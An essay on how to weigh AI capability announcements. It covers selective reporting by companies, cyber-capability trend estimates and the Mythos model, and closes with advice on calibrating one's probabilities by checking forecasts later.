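People who think public discussion errs towards hype have a strong argument from selection. Companies decide which results to announce, when, and in what words, and journalists often report them before any specialist has had time to check. After the enzyme announcement, shares in gene-editing companies fell, although nobody had shown that the new system could edit a gene. Kevin Weil's post about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems was quickly discredited, but only because the person who ran the website could correct him. Companies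 have also withheld models before, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Weak baselines and unpublished failures also make capabilities look greater than they are, so the errors don't cancel out as you read more announcements.

Later results support the view that people are too dismissive of capability claims. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. Experts' forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low as well. A critic who cited the failure on the industrial site in April was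 out of date by mid-May. Claims that sounded like marketing, such as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, have also come with proofs that specialists could examine.

Wrongly dismissing a claim can also do more harm than wrongly believing it. A hospital that believes an exaggerated warning about Mythos updates its software sooner than it had to, but if it ignores a correct one, it may lose its patients' records. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges governments to treat these capabilities as an urgent national security risk. A government could reasonably prepare for attacks on well-defended networks at a probability of 35%, or even 10%. The potential harm is a reason to prepare, but it shouldn't raise the government's estimate of the probability.

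In these two cases, the announcements were least reliable about circumstances: whether the defences were on, whether the discovery was new, and how much help the model had. The critics were good at spotting these problems but worse at judging how much ability remained after allowing for them. It makes sense to discount words like "autonomously" and "novel" heavily until someone outside the company has checked them, and to be much more cautious about assuming that a limitation will last.

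A reader can also find out which way she tends to err by recording her probabilities and checking them a year later. If she gave ten separate claims a 30% chance each and six turned out to be true, she has probably been too dismissive, because six or more would come true only about 5% of the time if each really had a 30% chance.
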